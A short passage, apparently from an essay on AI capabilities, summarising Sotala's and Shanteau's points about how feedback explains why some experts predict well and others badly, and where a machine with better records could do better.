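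Sotala also points out that a limit on prediction doesn't mean people are close to it. He cites a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists among those who perform badly. Shanteau attributes much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Where experts do badly because they get too little feedback, a machine with better records could do considerably better. Better records will help much less if the outcomes themselves are hard to predict, as may be the case for stockbrokers.
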